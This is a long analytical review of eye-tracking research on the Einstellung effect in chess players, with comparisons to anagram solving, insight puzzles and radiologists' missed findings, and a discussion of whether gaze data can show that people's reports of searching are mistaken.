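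In the manuscript version of the review, Bilalić and colleagues allow that people may fail to notice unwelcome information, or may notice it and discard it because it doesn't fit. Eye tracking is best suited to detecting the failure to notice. The opening specialists in the think-aloud study discarded information they had noticed.

The smothered mate sustains such a loop especially well because it works. A player who checks whether the knight can reach f7, or whether the rook must capture on g8, finds that the answer is yes. Each answer is correct and reassuring, but it only adds support for something that was never in doubt, that the smothered mate wins. The researchers had asked for the shortest win, and none of these checks shows whether a shorter one exists.

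In the one-solution problem the loop breaks early, because the same check on f7 reveals that the bishop can take the knight. This explains why those players moved on, but it explains less well why their looking time was equal from the start. If a recognized pattern captures attention at once, they should have looked more at f7, g8 and g5 until they saw that the plan failed. Perhaps they saw this within a few seconds, too soon for the difference to show much in a 10-second average.

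The researchers recorded where the players looked, and the players' own reports support the claim that they recognized the smothered mate first. The claim that their belief then grew stronger is an inference, because nobody measured their confidence as the seconds passed. The direction of cause is also an inference. Players may fail to think of the queen's move to h6 because they seldom look at that square, or they may seldom look there because the move has not occurred to them. To find out which, an experimenter would have to draw players' eyes to h6 and see whether more of them found the mate.

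The claim that the players were unaware of the bias assumes that their reports were sincere and that their gaze followed their attention. Their shock suggests that they were sincere. The link between gaze and attention is less certain. Sheridan and Reingold also suggest that the players may have been less motivated to search because they had already found a checkmate.

### Where the popular account goes further

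Bilalić and McLeod took part in the research, but their article makes stronger claims than the review. They write that the players "did not actually shift their gaze away" from the squares of the smothered mate. In the review, the players spent a little time on the squares of the mate in three, and the scale of the graph shows that at least half of their looking time went to squares outside the familiar set.

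The two accounts also differ on the one-solution problem. In the article, players first look at the squares of the smothered mate, realize that it fails, and then turn to other squares, as the loop predicts. The review describes an even split followed by a late shift, which fits the theory less well.

To work out the smothered mate, a player has to picture the knight on h6 and take account of the pawns on g7 and h7, since the mate depends on their blocking the king. So Bilalić and McLeod's strongest claim, that people under the influence of the effect are "literally blind" to details that could help them, cannot be right about h6. Neither can the wording in the online version, that people literally do not see such details. The five players missed that the queen could go to h6. They failed to connect a piece with a square, and an eye tracker cannot show directly which piece a player is imagining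 there.

### From chess to confirmation bias

Bilalić and colleagues suggest that the same loop may cause many other errors. The most similar is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence that supports a current view and neglect evidence that could count against it. They cite the psychologist Peter Wason, whose experiments in the 1960s found that people often look for confirming evidence even when they mean to test an idea objectively. Like Wason's participants, the chess players set out to test an idea, in their case that the smothered mate was the shortest win, but they spent much of their time looking at squares that could only confirm that it was a win.

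People who defend a political opinion or a scientific theory often have a stake in it, so it is hard to tell whether they overlook contrary evidence or are unwilling to accept it. The chess players had no such stake in the smothered mate, since their whole task was to find something shorter. If their attention was biased, the bias probably came from recognizing a familiar pattern, not from a wish to protect it.

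For the same reason, the chess result is a poor guide to cases where people do have such a wish. One of Bilalić and McLeod's examples comes from Stephen Jay Gould's *The Mismeasure of Man*. The French neurologist Paul Broca learned that French brains were smaller on average than German ones, and explained the difference by body size. When he found that women's brains were smaller than men's, he did not correct for body size. He had already used that correction, so he had not simply overlooked it. Bilalić and McLeod attribute the inconsistency to which conclusions he was willing to accept.

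Other examples in the review involve different mental processes. People recall fewer names of American states if the experimenter first gives them some of the names. They have nothing to look at, so any interference must occur within memory. In a 1949 experiment by Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, people needed much longer to identify playing cards with the wrong colour, such as a black three of hearts. Even when they saw a card for a full second, they often reported its usual colour. They misread evidence they were looking at, whereas the chess players seem to have spent too little time looking at the evidence they needed.

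Bilalić and colleagues also cite puzzles on which people return to the same method after it has failed repeatedly. The one-solution group, however, gave up the smothered mate once it failed. A loop that depends on constant confirmation should stop when a plan fails, so something else must keep people returning to the failed method in those puzzles.

In all these cases, existing knowledge affects what a person does next, but this is too general to show that the cases share a mechanism. In their review, Bilalić and colleagues present the idea as a proposal that they hope future work will test. They suggest recording people's eye movements and spoken thoughts as they solve Luchins's water-jug problems, and using brain imaging to find out whether people use the same control circuits to select memories and to select what to look at. Bilalić and McLeod are less cautious in their article, where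 they say research suggests that many known biases are variations of the Einstellung effect.

Bilalić and McLeod describe doctors who inherit a patient along with a colleague's diagnosis and miss details that contradict it. A test would need to separate two possible causes. If the new doctor never reads a result that contradicts the diagnosis, the error resembles the one the researchers attribute to the chess players. If the doctor reads the result and explains it away, they attended to the right evidence but misjudged it.

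## Later eye-tracking studies in chess, anagrams and X-ray reading

Eye tracking can help separate these two errors because it shows whether a person looked at the evidence they needed. Researchers have used it with new chess positions, word puzzles and medical images. Some of this work supports the idea that people keep looking at a familiar plan and miss a better one. In other studies, people missed things they had looked at directly. None of the studies repeated the original comparison, which tracked chess players' eyes while they claimed to be looking for a faster win than the one they already had.

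### A checkmate that almost works

In 2013, Sheridan and Reingold tested 17 experts, with an average Canadian rating of 2223, and 17 novices, who were active club players without ratings. Each player chose White's best move in 12 positions, with up to three minutes for each. Eight were fillers that hid the purpose of the experiment. The other four each seemed to contain a familiar checkmate in one corner of the board, but Black's defenders made the mate impossible, and White had a better move elsewhere. The researchers could therefore measure interest in the familiar plan by how long a player looked at that corner. Separating the plans in this way avoided much of the overlap that had made it harder to choose which squares to measure in the smothered-mate position.

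The familiar move was good in only the first of the four problems. White could give check with a bishop on a7, which improved White's position, but moving a knight to g2 was stronger. In the other three problems, the familiar move was a blunder that lost material or badly weakened White's position. One of these blunders was an apparent smothered mate that failed for the same reason as in the earlier one-solution problem.

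On the first problem, eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 novices chose the bishop check. The other nine experts moved the knight to g2 or c2, both of which were counted as optimal. The researchers divided each player's time into quarters and tested whether the time spent looking at the corner changed from one quarter to the next.

| Players and problems | Looking time for the corner | Test of the trend |
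|---|---|---|
| 9 experts who found a better move, first problem | Fell | F(1, 34) = 43.45, p < .001 |
| 8 experts who chose the bishop check, first problem | No reliable change | F < 1 |
| 8 novices who chose the bishop check, first problem | No reliable change | F(1, 30) = 1.76, p = .194 |
| 17 experts, three blunder problems | Fell | F(1, 66) = 79.88, p < .001 |
| 17 novices, three blunder problems | Fell | F(1, 66) = 10.84, p < .01 |

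F compares the size of a pattern with the random variation around it, and p is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real pattern. A reliable trend in one group and none in another doesn't prove that the groups differ, especially with only eight or nine players in each, so the direct comparisons are better evidence. Looking time changed differently in the experts who found a better move and the experts who chose the check (F(3, 45) = 3.65, p < .05), and the difference from the novices who chose it was clearer (F(3, 45) = 9.21, p < .001). The trend tests in the table also seem to have treated each player's four quarters as independent observations. Nine players with four quarters each give 36 values, and fitting a straight line to 36 values leaves 34 degrees of freedom, the number in the first row. Four measurements of the same person are not independent, so the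 table's very large F values deserve less weight than the direct comparisons.

The falling trend also does not show what caused what. The successful experts may have found the knight move because they stopped looking at the corner, or they may have thought of the knight move first and then looked at the other side of the board to check it.

When the familiar move was a blunder, every expert and most novices avoided it, and both groups gradually looked away from the corner. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that the blunder itself provides feedback. A player who works through it finds that it fails, and so has a reason to look for something else. The bishop check provides no such feedback, because it does help White.

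This explanation is plausible, but the experiment is a limited test of it. Only one problem had a good familiar move, so the difference could come from something else about that position. Every player also saw the problems in the same order, with the good move first, and may have grown wary of attacks in the corner by the later problems, though some of the fillers ended in checkmate, which would have made the pattern harder to spot. In the second think-aloud experiment, even some International Masters and Grandmasters missed the right move although the familiar one led to a forced loss. A bad familiar move probably stops holding players' attention only if they can see fairly easily that it is bad.

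### Why looking time can mislead

Across all four problems, experts and novices spent almost exactly the same share of their time looking at the corner, but they distributed that time differently.

| Measure for the corner | Experts | Novices | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before the first look | 0.41 s | 0.72 s | Yes |
| Average length of a dwell | 2.4 s | 3.4 s | Yes |
| Number of dwells | 27 | 18 | Yes |
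| Total time | 52.0 s | 51.4 s | No |
| Looking time | 62% | 63% | No |

On the first problem, the experts who found a better move made more dwells in the corner than those who chose the bishop check (F(1, 15) = 12.34, p < .01), and the gap widened over time. So the successful experts kept returning to the corner even as they spent a smaller share of their time there.

Sheridan and Reingold think these players were working out how the better move would affect the pieces in the corner. One expert explained afterward that a knight had been out of play, and that from c2 it could go on to b4 and perhaps a6, where it could join the attack. A player thinking this way has to look at the corner but is no longer stuck on the bishop check. The researchers therefore warn that looking time alone may overestimate how strongly a familiar move holds a player's attention, and they recommend counting dwells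 as well.

The warning applies to the 2008 experiment, where Bilalić and colleagues reported only looking time. A count of dwells might have helped show whether their five players were trying out new moves around the king, but it wouldn't have settled the question, because someone who keeps returning to a plan they can't give up would also make many short dwells. The experts made more and shorter dwells than the novices on the blunder problems too, so the pattern may partly reflect chess skill. The experts' ratings ranged from 1876 to 2580, and those who solved the first problem may simply have been the stronger players.

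Sheridan and Reingold (2014), in *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information*, used pairs of chess positions that differed only in whether one piece was a bishop or a knight. The swap moved the best move to a different part of the board, so a region that was relevant in one version was irrelevant in the other. Experts made an average of 2.19 fixations on their first visit to a relevant region and 1.39 on their first visit to an irrelevant one, while novices made about two in either case. The 17 experts had the same average and range of ratings as those in the 2013 study, so they were probably the same people. The analysis covered only trials in which the player found the best move, but it shows that strong players' eyes can respond to what matters within a few fixations. So when experts look at the wrong region for a long time in positions with a tempting familiar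 move, it is unlikely to be because they are generally unable to find the right one.

The other study raises a problem for measures based on individual squares. Küchelmann, Velentzas and colleagues (2024), in *Expertise-dependent visuocognitive performance of chess players in mating tasks*, asked 58 players to find checkmates on a real board while wearing eye-tracking glasses. Among experts, 60% of fixations fell on empty squares in the easy problems and 72% in the medium ones, compared with about 51% and 57% among less skilled players. Küchelmann and colleagues connect this with chunks, which experts may take in from a point between the pieces. If so, a measure that uses seven squares, like the one in the 2008 experiment, will miss some of the time that a strong player spends on either plan, so it is safer to measure gaze across a whole corner of the board.

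### What the 2013 study replicated

Sheridan and Reingold replicated the gaze pattern in a different laboratory, with a different position and more players. Players who settled for a good familiar move kept looking at it. The design was also better in one respect, because a single position produced both players who found the better solution and players who missed it. Bilalić and colleagues had needed two versions of a position to compare these groups.

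The 2013 study did not test whether players' reports of their thinking matched where they looked. Players were asked to find White's best move as quickly and accurately as possible, so someone who liked the bishop check had no particular reason to keep searching. They described their thinking only at the end of the session, and nobody recorded what they believed they were doing while their eyes stayed on the corner.

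Their answers suggest that many of them had good reason to look there. Of the 16 players who chose the check, two experts and four novices had not ruled out that it led to checkmate. One novice said, "By moving the bishop in, it is a checkmate." A player who believes this can sensibly stop looking for alternatives. The other ten thought the check would improve White's position, although several of the experts doubted that it was the best move. These experts are the closest match to the players in the 2008 experiment, but doubting a move is different from claiming to search for another.

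The players' memories generally matched where they had looked. Most said they had considered the familiar move first, and their eyes had reached the corner in well under a second. The nine successful experts said they had ruled out the mate and then turned to the rest of the board, and the time they spent looking at the corner had fallen. Retrospective reports may be too coarse to reveal a mismatch lasting a few seconds, but the study gives no sign of one.

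### A familiar word that slows people without holding their gaze

Ellis and Reingold (2014), in *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving*, looked for a similar effect in a skill that most adults have. Sixty students each attempted 72 anagrams. Each anagram had three letters together in the middle of the screen and three single letters around them. The students had 45 seconds to make a five-letter word from the middle letters and two of the single ones. The remaining letter was a distractor. The middle letters spelled a word in half of the trials and were scrambled in the rest. If the answer was TOUCH, for example, they might be CUT or TCU.

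The students solved 53% of the anagrams and ran out of time on 43%. They were only mildly hindered when the middle letters spelled a word. Correct answers then took 15.3 seconds on average, compared with 13.4 seconds when the middle letters did not spell a word, and the students solved almost the same share of anagrams in both conditions (52% and 54%).

When the middle letters formed a word, they did not attract the students' eyes. Each look at them was shorter, and each look at a single letter was longer. Ellis and Reingold suggest that a word is easy to hold in memory, which frees people to look elsewhere, but that inserting new letters into it is harder because it already forms a unit. Students might also have been searching for answers that resembled the word in sound or meaning, which an eye tracker could not detect.

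A familiar idea can therefore interfere with problem solving even when people's gaze isn't biased toward it. From the eye-tracking data alone, an observer might have concluded that students found the familiar word easier to set aside, when it was slowing them down. The comparison with chess is loose, though, because the smothered mate is a correct answer that players can keep checking, while students had no reason to keep verifying CUT, which is never an answer to the anagram. The middle letters also always belonged to the solution, so looking at them was not a sign of being stuck.

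### Progress that people do not report

The anagram studies also compared people's gaze with their reports of their own thinking. The chess players' reports had suggested a wider search than their gaze did, whereas the anagram solvers' gaze showed progress that they did not report.

In *Eye movements reveal solution knowledge prior to insight* (Ellis, Glaholt and Reingold, 2011), people saw five letters arranged in a circle. Four of the letters made a word, and the fifth, a consonant, was a distractor. At first, people looked at the distractor as much as at the consonants in the solution. Several seconds before they answered, they began to look at it less, and on average the decline was gradual. This happened whether or not they reported that the answer had come to them suddenly. The researchers take this to mean that people had partial knowledge of the solution before they were aware of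 it.

Ellis and Reingold found a similar pattern with their six-letter anagrams. After each trial, students chose a description of how they had solved it, and for 69% of the correct answers they chose one in which the solution "came to mind suddenly". In the first half of these trials they looked equally at the distractor and the other single letters, and in the second half they looked less at the distractor. Their gaze shifted in the same way on trials they described as step-by-step solutions. On unsolved anagrams, they looked slightly more at the distractor than at the letters they needed.

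The students may already have found the word and been checking it before they pressed the button. Ellis and Reingold reduced this risk by telling them to answer at once without verifying. But they compared only the two halves of each trial. Trials took 14 seconds on average, so the second half lasted about seven, and their data alone cannot show how long before the answer the shift began.

Averaging across trials can also make sudden changes look gradual. Suppose that on every trial a person abruptly stops looking at the distractor at some moment between five seconds and one second before answering. If those moments are spread evenly, the average will decline smoothly, reaching its halfway point three seconds before the answer, when the change has happened in half of the trials. This doesn't undermine the evidence that people's gaze shifts before they answer, but it weakens the evidence that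 their knowledge builds up gradually.

Attempts to repeat the result have been mixed. Murray, Sutter and colleagues (2022), in *Incorporation of prior knowledge and habits while solving anagrams*, recorded 29 students and found no sign that those who solved an anagram looked at its key letter pairs later in the trial than those who failed. On average, these looks came 52% of the way through solved trials and 50% of the way through unsolved ones. However, Murray and colleagues used no distractor, and they point out that an average over the whole trial, which could last up to 210 seconds, could easily miss a change confined to the last few seconds. They also describe Lapteva's *Eye movements as indicator of solution knowledge in anagram solving* as a conceptual replication of the original finding, in which people turned away from the distractor more when the solution was a common word.

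In Murray and colleagues' pilot tests, students often didn't look directly at large, clear letters because they could read them from the corner of the eye. The researchers had to make the letters smaller and fainter and move them farther apart before gaze became a usable measure. Chess pieces on a screen are also large and clear, so players may be able to see them without looking directly at them.

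Studies of matchstick puzzles have also examined how gaze changes before a solution. Each puzzle is a false sum in Roman numerals, such as IV = III + III, that the solver must correct by moving one stick. (Here, moving the first stick to the other side of the V gives VI.) Knoblich, Ohlsson and Raney (2001), in *An eye movement study of insight problem solving*, tracked the eye movements of 24 people working on such puzzles. According to *Metareasoning*, a 2025 review, people first looked at parts of the sum that didn't matter, and the successful ones turned to the relevant parts only in the final third of the attempt. However, *Tracing Cognitive Processes in Insight Problem Solving*, a 2023 reanalysis that used finer time divisions on data from 61 people, describes solvers who began to look at the important parts long before they found the answer. It contrasts them with a second dataset in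 which the shift came suddenly, just before the solution, and argues that standard comparisons of averages are poor at detecting such jumps.

People seem to judge their own progress poorly on this kind of puzzle. *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, a 2026 review, describes experiments in which the psychologist Metcalfe asked people at regular intervals how close they felt to a solution. They could tell when they were getting close on routine mathematics problems, but not on insight puzzles. This makes it more believable that a chess player could misjudge a search, although Metcalfe's participants failed to notice that they were about to succeed, while the chess players seem to have missed that they were still looking at the familiar plan.

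### Second abnormalities on X-rays

Radiologists have studied a closer practical parallel for more than 50 years. A radiologist who finds one abnormality on an image becomes more likely to miss another. This is usually called "satisfaction of search", because researchers in the 1960s assumed that radiologists felt satisfied after the first finding and stopped searching too soon.

Researchers can use eye tracking to study where such a search goes wrong. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how Kundel and Nodine classified the errors of radiologists looking for lung nodules (small spots on the lung). If a reader's eyes never came within 2.8 degrees of a missed nodule, they called it a search error. If the eyes rested there for less than 600 milliseconds, it was a recognition error, and if they stayed longer, it was a decision error.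 About 30% of the errors were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors. So readers had looked at or very near about 70% of the nodules they missed.

Samuel and colleagues (1995), in *Mechanism of Satisfaction of Search*, applied this approach to images with more than one abnormality. Eight radiologists read chest X-rays with simulated nodules added. They were worse at detecting the nodules when the image also contained a real abnormality. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, a review of this research, report that the radiologists had looked at about 90% of the nodules they missed. However, they looked at missed nodules for a prolonged time only when the image was otherwise normal.

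A time limit makes this result harder to interpret. Adamo and colleagues note that the radiologists had at most 30 seconds per image and ran out of time on more than 80% of trials. With more time, they might have returned to the nodules they had passed over.

In *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1998), 20 radiologists saw the same chest X-rays with and without an added nodule. This time the researchers measured whether the nodule caused readers to miss the real abnormality. The nodule did cause misses, but not by drawing readers' eyes away. When readers missed the abnormality on images with a nodule, they had looked at the abnormality's region for an average of 9.4 seconds, compared with 9.5 seconds when they detected it on images without a nodule. The sample of cases was small, as only nine of the ten images contained a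 real abnormality. Still, these readers evidently looked in the right place for long enough and missed the abnormality anyway.

A reader who looks at an abnormality for a long time and still misses it may have noticed and dismissed it, or may never have recognised it as unusual. The 600-millisecond rule would count the long look as evidence of recognition and rejection, but a person can look at something for several seconds without recognising it. In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect* (2000), Berbaum, Franken and colleagues asked 20 readers to say aloud which features and regions they were considering. The readers' remarks suggested that most of the errors were failures of recognition. According to Adamo and colleagues, the share of decision errors was smaller than a classification by looking time alone had suggested. In this case, the verbal reports corrected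 an inference from gaze.

More recent work also counts against a fixed time limit. *Errors in visual search*, a 2025 paper, notes that a glance from two degrees away may be enough to identify a bold target but not a faint one. *Microsaccade Dynamics Enhance Nodule Detection and Discriminate Reader Expertise Levels*, a 2026 study of chest X-rays, reports that time spent looking at an abnormality is not enough to detect it. Very small eye movements during the look also seem to matter, particularly when the abnormality is subtle.

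Some missed findings are of a different kind. *Cause of satisfaction of search effects in contrast studies* (1996) reports on ten radiologists reading abdominal images in which a contrast agent made some regions stand out. They spent less time looking at the other regions than they did on plain X-rays, and their errors came mainly from faulty scanning. This resembles Bilalić and colleagues' explanation of the chess result, that attention to one set of features reduces attention to others. When people search for the letter T among L-like shapes in simple laboratory displays, they never look at about half of the second targets they miss.

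Drew, Vo and colleagues (2011), in *Searching in Three Dimensions*, report that the findings readers miss on chest CT scans are also often in places they never looked. A CT scan is a stack of images that a reader moves through slice by slice. Drew and colleagues suggest that readers who pause on a slice may overestimate how thoroughly they have searched it, and that feedback about their eye position could warn them. This is the closest the radiology research comes to the chess players' mistake, but Drew and colleagues offer it as a possibility in a conference abstract, not as a measurement of what readers believed.

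The evidence is mixed on whether people search for long enough after finding the first target. In some experiments, they spend as much time on images with two targets as on images with one. In others, the people who stop soonest after the first target are the most likely to miss the second, and people who expect a second target search for longer. Adamo and colleagues conclude that no single theory explains all of these errors.

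A laboratory result from Cain and Mitroff closely parallels the one-solution problem in chess. When they removed the first target from the display as soon as a person found it, people missed fewer second targets. The researchers think a target that stays visible keeps taking up working memory, the small store of information a person can hold in mind at once. The same could be true of a smothered mate that remains available on the board, but nobody has measured the chess players' memory load.

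The X-ray studies are also relevant to a doctor who inherits a colleague's diagnosis. *Seeing isn't necessarily believing* (2020) combined eye tracking with verbal reports to study how patient histories affect radiologists. The study indicates that the accuracy of the case notes influences what radiologists detect, and that looking at a possible abnormality for long enough helps protect them from misleading notes.

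### Recent studies that recorded both gaze and speech

In *Ambient and focal attention during complex problem-solving*, Guo, Pannasch and colleagues (2024) reanalysed recordings of 45 students who spent ten minutes planning a tool for sorting Lego bricks. The students thought aloud while wearing eye-tracking glasses, and the researchers matched each word to the fixations that accompanied it. Coders identified 2,854 moments when a student's remarks showed a change of direction, often marked by a pause or an "um".

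The fixation during which such a change began was longer than those just before it and nearly all of those just after. This suggests that a spoken change of direction corresponds to a real event in the student's thinking. Guo and colleagues also argue that students moved from broad scanning before a change to close inspection after it, but the evidence for this is weaker. The overall difference from stretches of uninterrupted talk was about 7 milliseconds, while the glasses sampled gaze only every 33 milliseconds. The researchers also grouped students by whether their fixations became longer or shorter after a change of direction, then tested for that same difference within each group, so the grouping itself produced some of the differences they found.

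The design problem had no familiar solution to compete with better ones, and the coders looked for changes of direction rather than statements that the person was searching. The study therefore doesn't show whether people who say they are looking for alternatives are doing so, though it does show that speech and gaze can be matched closely enough to test this.

What players say about their thinking may also be unreliable. *Comparing Aha! Moments in Problem Solving and Generative Ideation* (2026) notes growing evidence that people report fewer impasses than their behaviour indicates. An impasse is a period when someone makes no progress and has run out of ideas. If chess players also fail to notice that they are stuck, they could sincerely report searching while going over the same moves. But a pause that researchers classify as an impasse may be productive thinking, so some of the discrepancy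 could come from the behavioural measures.

Asking people to talk can also change what they do. *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems* (2025) describes experiments in which people who had to put their thoughts into words solved fewer insight problems but did equally well on other problems. In the 2000 X-ray study, however, talking seems to have reduced the errors, perhaps because it made the readers more systematic. In a new version of the chess experiment, players would need to comment often to establish when they were searching, and commenting might make them better or worse at finding the faster mate.

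## Whether gaze can show that a report of searching is wrong

Even a gaze recording matched second by second to a player's remarks would need interpretation. Concluding from the 2008 recordings that the five players were not searching requires three assumptions: that they were attending to the squares they looked at, that attending to those squares meant thinking about the smothered mate, and that someone thinking about the smothered mate cannot look for a faster win at the same time. All three are doubtful to some degree, and the last is the weakest.

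### From the eyes to attention

Most eye-tracking research assumes that people are thinking about what they are looking at. The best-known version of this idea comes from a 1980 theory of reading by the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter, who proposed that readers keep their eyes on a word for as long as they are working on it. The assumption suits reading fairly well, because readers take in one word after another and have to look at or near each word to see it clearly.

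Something similar holds for chess on average. When Sheridan and Reingold swapped a bishop for a knight, both experts and novices looked longer, over the whole attempt, at whichever region mattered for the best move. But that result comes only from successful attempts, and players who search without success may use their eyes differently.

People can also attend to something without looking at it, as a footballer does when watching a teammate from the corner of the eye. But many researchers think the eyes cannot move to a place unless attention goes there too, according to *People are unable to recognize or report on their own eye movements* (Clarke, Mahon and colleagues, 2017). If so, a look at f7 is good evidence that a player attended to f7, at least as their eyes arrived, but the absence of looks at h6 is much weaker evidence that the player never attended to h6. The argument that the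 players did not search depends heavily on this weaker kind of evidence.

### How much an expert sees at once

Chess experts are an especially difficult case because they take in a wide area of the board at a glance. In *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players*, Reingold, Charness and colleagues (2001) measured this area in 16 novices, eight intermediate players and eight experts with an average Canadian rating of 2278. Two positions, identical except for one piece, alternated on a screen for one second each, with a brief blank between them. The players had to find the piece that changed.

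A round window followed each player's gaze, and the computer replaced the pieces outside it with gray blobs. After every eight trials, the computer compared the player's speed with a benchmark set from their own trials without a window. It enlarged the window if they had been slower and shrank it if they had been faster. A player's visual span was the size at which the window settled, roughly the smallest one that did not slow them down.

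On positions from real games, the experts' visual span was much larger than anyone else's. When the researchers shuffled the pieces among the occupied squares, the experts had no reliable advantage, so their wide span came from knowing chess rather than from better eyesight.

The window was initially five squares across and covered about 19 squares. If a player can take in that much while looking at f7, they can see six of the seven squares that Bilalić and colleagues counted, including h6 and missing only the bishop's square, b2. A player could therefore examine most of what the mate in three requires while the eye tracker recorded them looking at a square that matters for the smothered mate.

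The squares in that experiment were only about 1.6 degrees wide, and the same pieces would be farther apart on a larger display. But Reingold and colleagues also tested 40 other people with squares about 3 degrees wide. The ten experts had an average rating of 2117, within the Candidate Master range. Everyone had to decide whether a king was in check on a three-by-three board, starting with their eyes on the empty centre square. Experts answered without moving their eyes on 15.9% of trials, compared with 2.6% for intermediate players and 1.6% for novices. They were also faster and made fewer errors. So experts sometimes worked out how the pieces were related without looking directly at any of them.

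A wide visual span makes any single fixation hard to interpret, but it is less of a problem when comparing groups. The Candidate Masters who saw only the one-solution problem presumably had equally wide spans, yet they spent at least an equal share of their looking time on the squares of the mate in three, the better solution. A wide span alone therefore cannot explain why the other five looked so little at those squares.

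### Searching a position that is not on the screen

The two wins start with the same move, so a player looking for the faster one has to try out moves in an imagined position, with the queen on e6 and the black king on h8. The screen still shows them on e2 and g8.

Gaze probably follows such imagined moves to some extent. *Looking for Creativity* describes evidence that people's eye movements reflect what is in a scene they are imagining. In an experiment described in *Goal-directed and stimulus-driven selection of internal representations*, when people turned their attention to one of several items they were remembering, their gaze shifted toward where it had been, although there was no longer anything to see.

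The link is loose, however. In the last experiment in *The eyes don't have it*, people looked at remembered locations more than elsewhere only when markers on the screen still showed where the items had been. When people looked back spontaneously, their fixations were not associated with how precisely they remembered the items. Theorists also disagree about whether such looks help people remember or are only a by-product of remembering, according to *The role of eye movements and covert shifts of attention*.

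Every square on a chessboard stays visible, so a player who imagines the queen on h6 will probably look there more often than chance would predict. But a player could also consider the move for a second or two and reject it without looking at h6, and the gaze recording would not show that they had considered it.

### What people know about their own eye movements

People know little about where they look, so the five players could have thought they were searching properly without noticing that their eyes were staying on the old plan.

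In one of the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, 32 people searched crowded scenes from the *Where's Wally?* books for a target that a recorded voice described. Later they saw each scene again with two lines drawn over it, one tracing their own eye movements and the other someone else's, and tried to pick their own. They did no better than guessing when the other person had searched for the same target, but were right between 64% and 77% of the time when the other person had searched for something different. Clarke and colleagues infer that people worked out what each line's owner had been looking for and compared it with the goal they remembered having, rather than remembering the eye movements.

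In another experiment, people saw a photograph for three seconds, named about five objects from it, and then said whether they had looked directly at a particular object. The researchers' statistical model gives the probability that they said yes.

| Object | Probability of answering "yes, I looked at it" |
|---|---|
| Neither looked at nor named | 14% |
| Looked at but not named | 33% |
| Named but not looked at | 63% |

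People were more likely to claim they had looked at something they remembered than at something they had actually looked at. Similarly, a chess player who had thought about the bishop on b2 might believe they had looked at it.

People find it hard to recognize even a single eye movement of their own. Clarke and colleagues had 28 people look from the centre of a screen to a target and then watch an immediate replay of either that movement or someone else's. They correctly judged whose movement it was 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

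Võ, Aizenman and Wolfe (2016), in *You think you know where you looked?*, asked people to recall their eye movements after searching scenes or watching for changes in them, and described them as "surprisingly bad" at this. Kok, Aizenman and colleagues (2017), in *Even if I showed you where you looked*, gave 17 observers three seconds to search a picture, then asked them to click on 12 places where they thought they had just looked. Circles around the clicks overlapped with circles around the real fixations by 26%. Chance would have given 21%, and the highest achievable score was 66%, so the observers achieved only about a ninth of the possible improvement over chance. On some trials a bright spot followed the observer's gaze during the search, but this raised the overlap only to 28%.

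Marti, Bayet and Dehaene (2015), in *Subjective report of eye fixations during serial search*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Eleven people searched for a red T among other letters, and after each trial they clicked everywhere they thought their eyes had rested. The clicks matched 55% of their fixations, compared with 22% of those from a random trial. But the clicks also matched 53% of the fixations from another trial in which the same person searched the same display, so much of the accuracy could come from knowing where one tends to look. The order of the clicks is better evidence of memory, because its correlation with the order of the fixations was 0.63 for the same trial and only 0.11 for the other trial with that display.

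In this experiment, the fixations that people failed to report fitted their strategy less well than those they reported, falling less often on red letters. A chess player who means to look for new moves might likewise fail to notice glances at f7 that do not serve that aim.

People also reported fixations that had never happened, which made up 31% of their clicks. Trials with more of these false reports took longer, and fixations near a false report lasted 206 milliseconds on average, compared with 182 milliseconds near an accurate one. Marti and colleagues suggest that people sometimes moved their attention while their eyes stayed still and later reported this as an eye movement. If they are right, some reports that disagreed with the eye tracker described a real part of the search that the tracker could not detect.

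Clarke and colleagues doubt that these participants remembered the eye movements themselves. They think people could have recalled their strategy and reconstructed a plausible path from it, or searched in a way that would be easy to report. In *Where have eye been?*, Foulsham and Kingstone (2013) found that people could tell their own fixations from someone else's on the same picture slightly more often than chance. Clarke and colleagues object similarly that someone who remembers an object can guess, often correctly, that they looked at it.

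### Reporting an aim and reporting a process

The players' eye movements don't make their reports false, because the players did not say where they were looking. They reported an aim, which was to find a shorter win, and not the process they used, such as going through the queen's moves one by one. A player who keeps looking at the same squares may be searching badly but can still be trying to find a shorter win.

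Gaze can be evidence against a report of a process. If a player said they had examined every queen move after the first check, but their eyes had hardly left f7 and g8, that would be good reason to doubt the report. A stated aim is much harder to contradict with gaze, because a person can pursue an aim narrowly or ineffectively. People are also better able to report an aim, because they can keep it in mind throughout the search, while their gaze shifts several times a second.

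People can misreport a process when they infer it from their aim. The participants in Clarke and colleagues' picture search seem to have done this when they chose the path that fitted the goal they remembered. Similarly, a chess player who remembers wanting a faster mate may conclude that they searched the board properly. This would explain why the five players were shocked to learn that they had missed one, and it would make their original statement an honest mistake.

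People are sometimes right about their own mental steps. *Introspection during visual search* (2014) concludes that people can monitor purely mental processes in elementary tasks without relying on observing their own behaviour. That conclusion may not extend to searching through imagined chess positions, which is far from elementary.

### Five explanations of the gap

At least five explanations could account for why players said they were searching while their eyes stayed mostly on the familiar plan. These explanations predict different things after a player finds the smothered mate.

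| Explanation | Gaze | Timing | One-solution problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report was false | The eyes stay on the plan or wander | The player answers once they have checked the plan | The player now has to search, and succeeds |
| The player meant to search widely, but the familiar plan kept drawing their attention | The eyes leave the plan briefly and keep returning | Extra time helps little | The player succeeds after seeing that the plan fails |
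| The search took place in memory | The eyes show little of what the player is considering | The search can be long or short | The player succeeds, but their gaze again shows little of the search |
| The search was real but brief | The eyes leave the plan for a few seconds, which an average can hide | Extra time helps a great deal | The player succeeds because they keep going |
| The player was trying to shorten the smothered mate itself | The eyes stay on the plan | The search ends soon, as there are few variations to try | The player succeeds because all the variations need f7, which Black now guards |

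All five explanations predict that players will solve the one-solution problem, so the fact that they all did cannot help us choose.

The least likely explanation is that the players knowingly reported a search they hadn't made. In the think-aloud experiment, players went on for a median of about eight seconds after finding a forced win, and the eye-tracked players' shock makes little sense if they knew they hadn't searched. It is harder to rule out that the players spent the extra seconds checking the smothered mate and sincerely described this as looking for something better.

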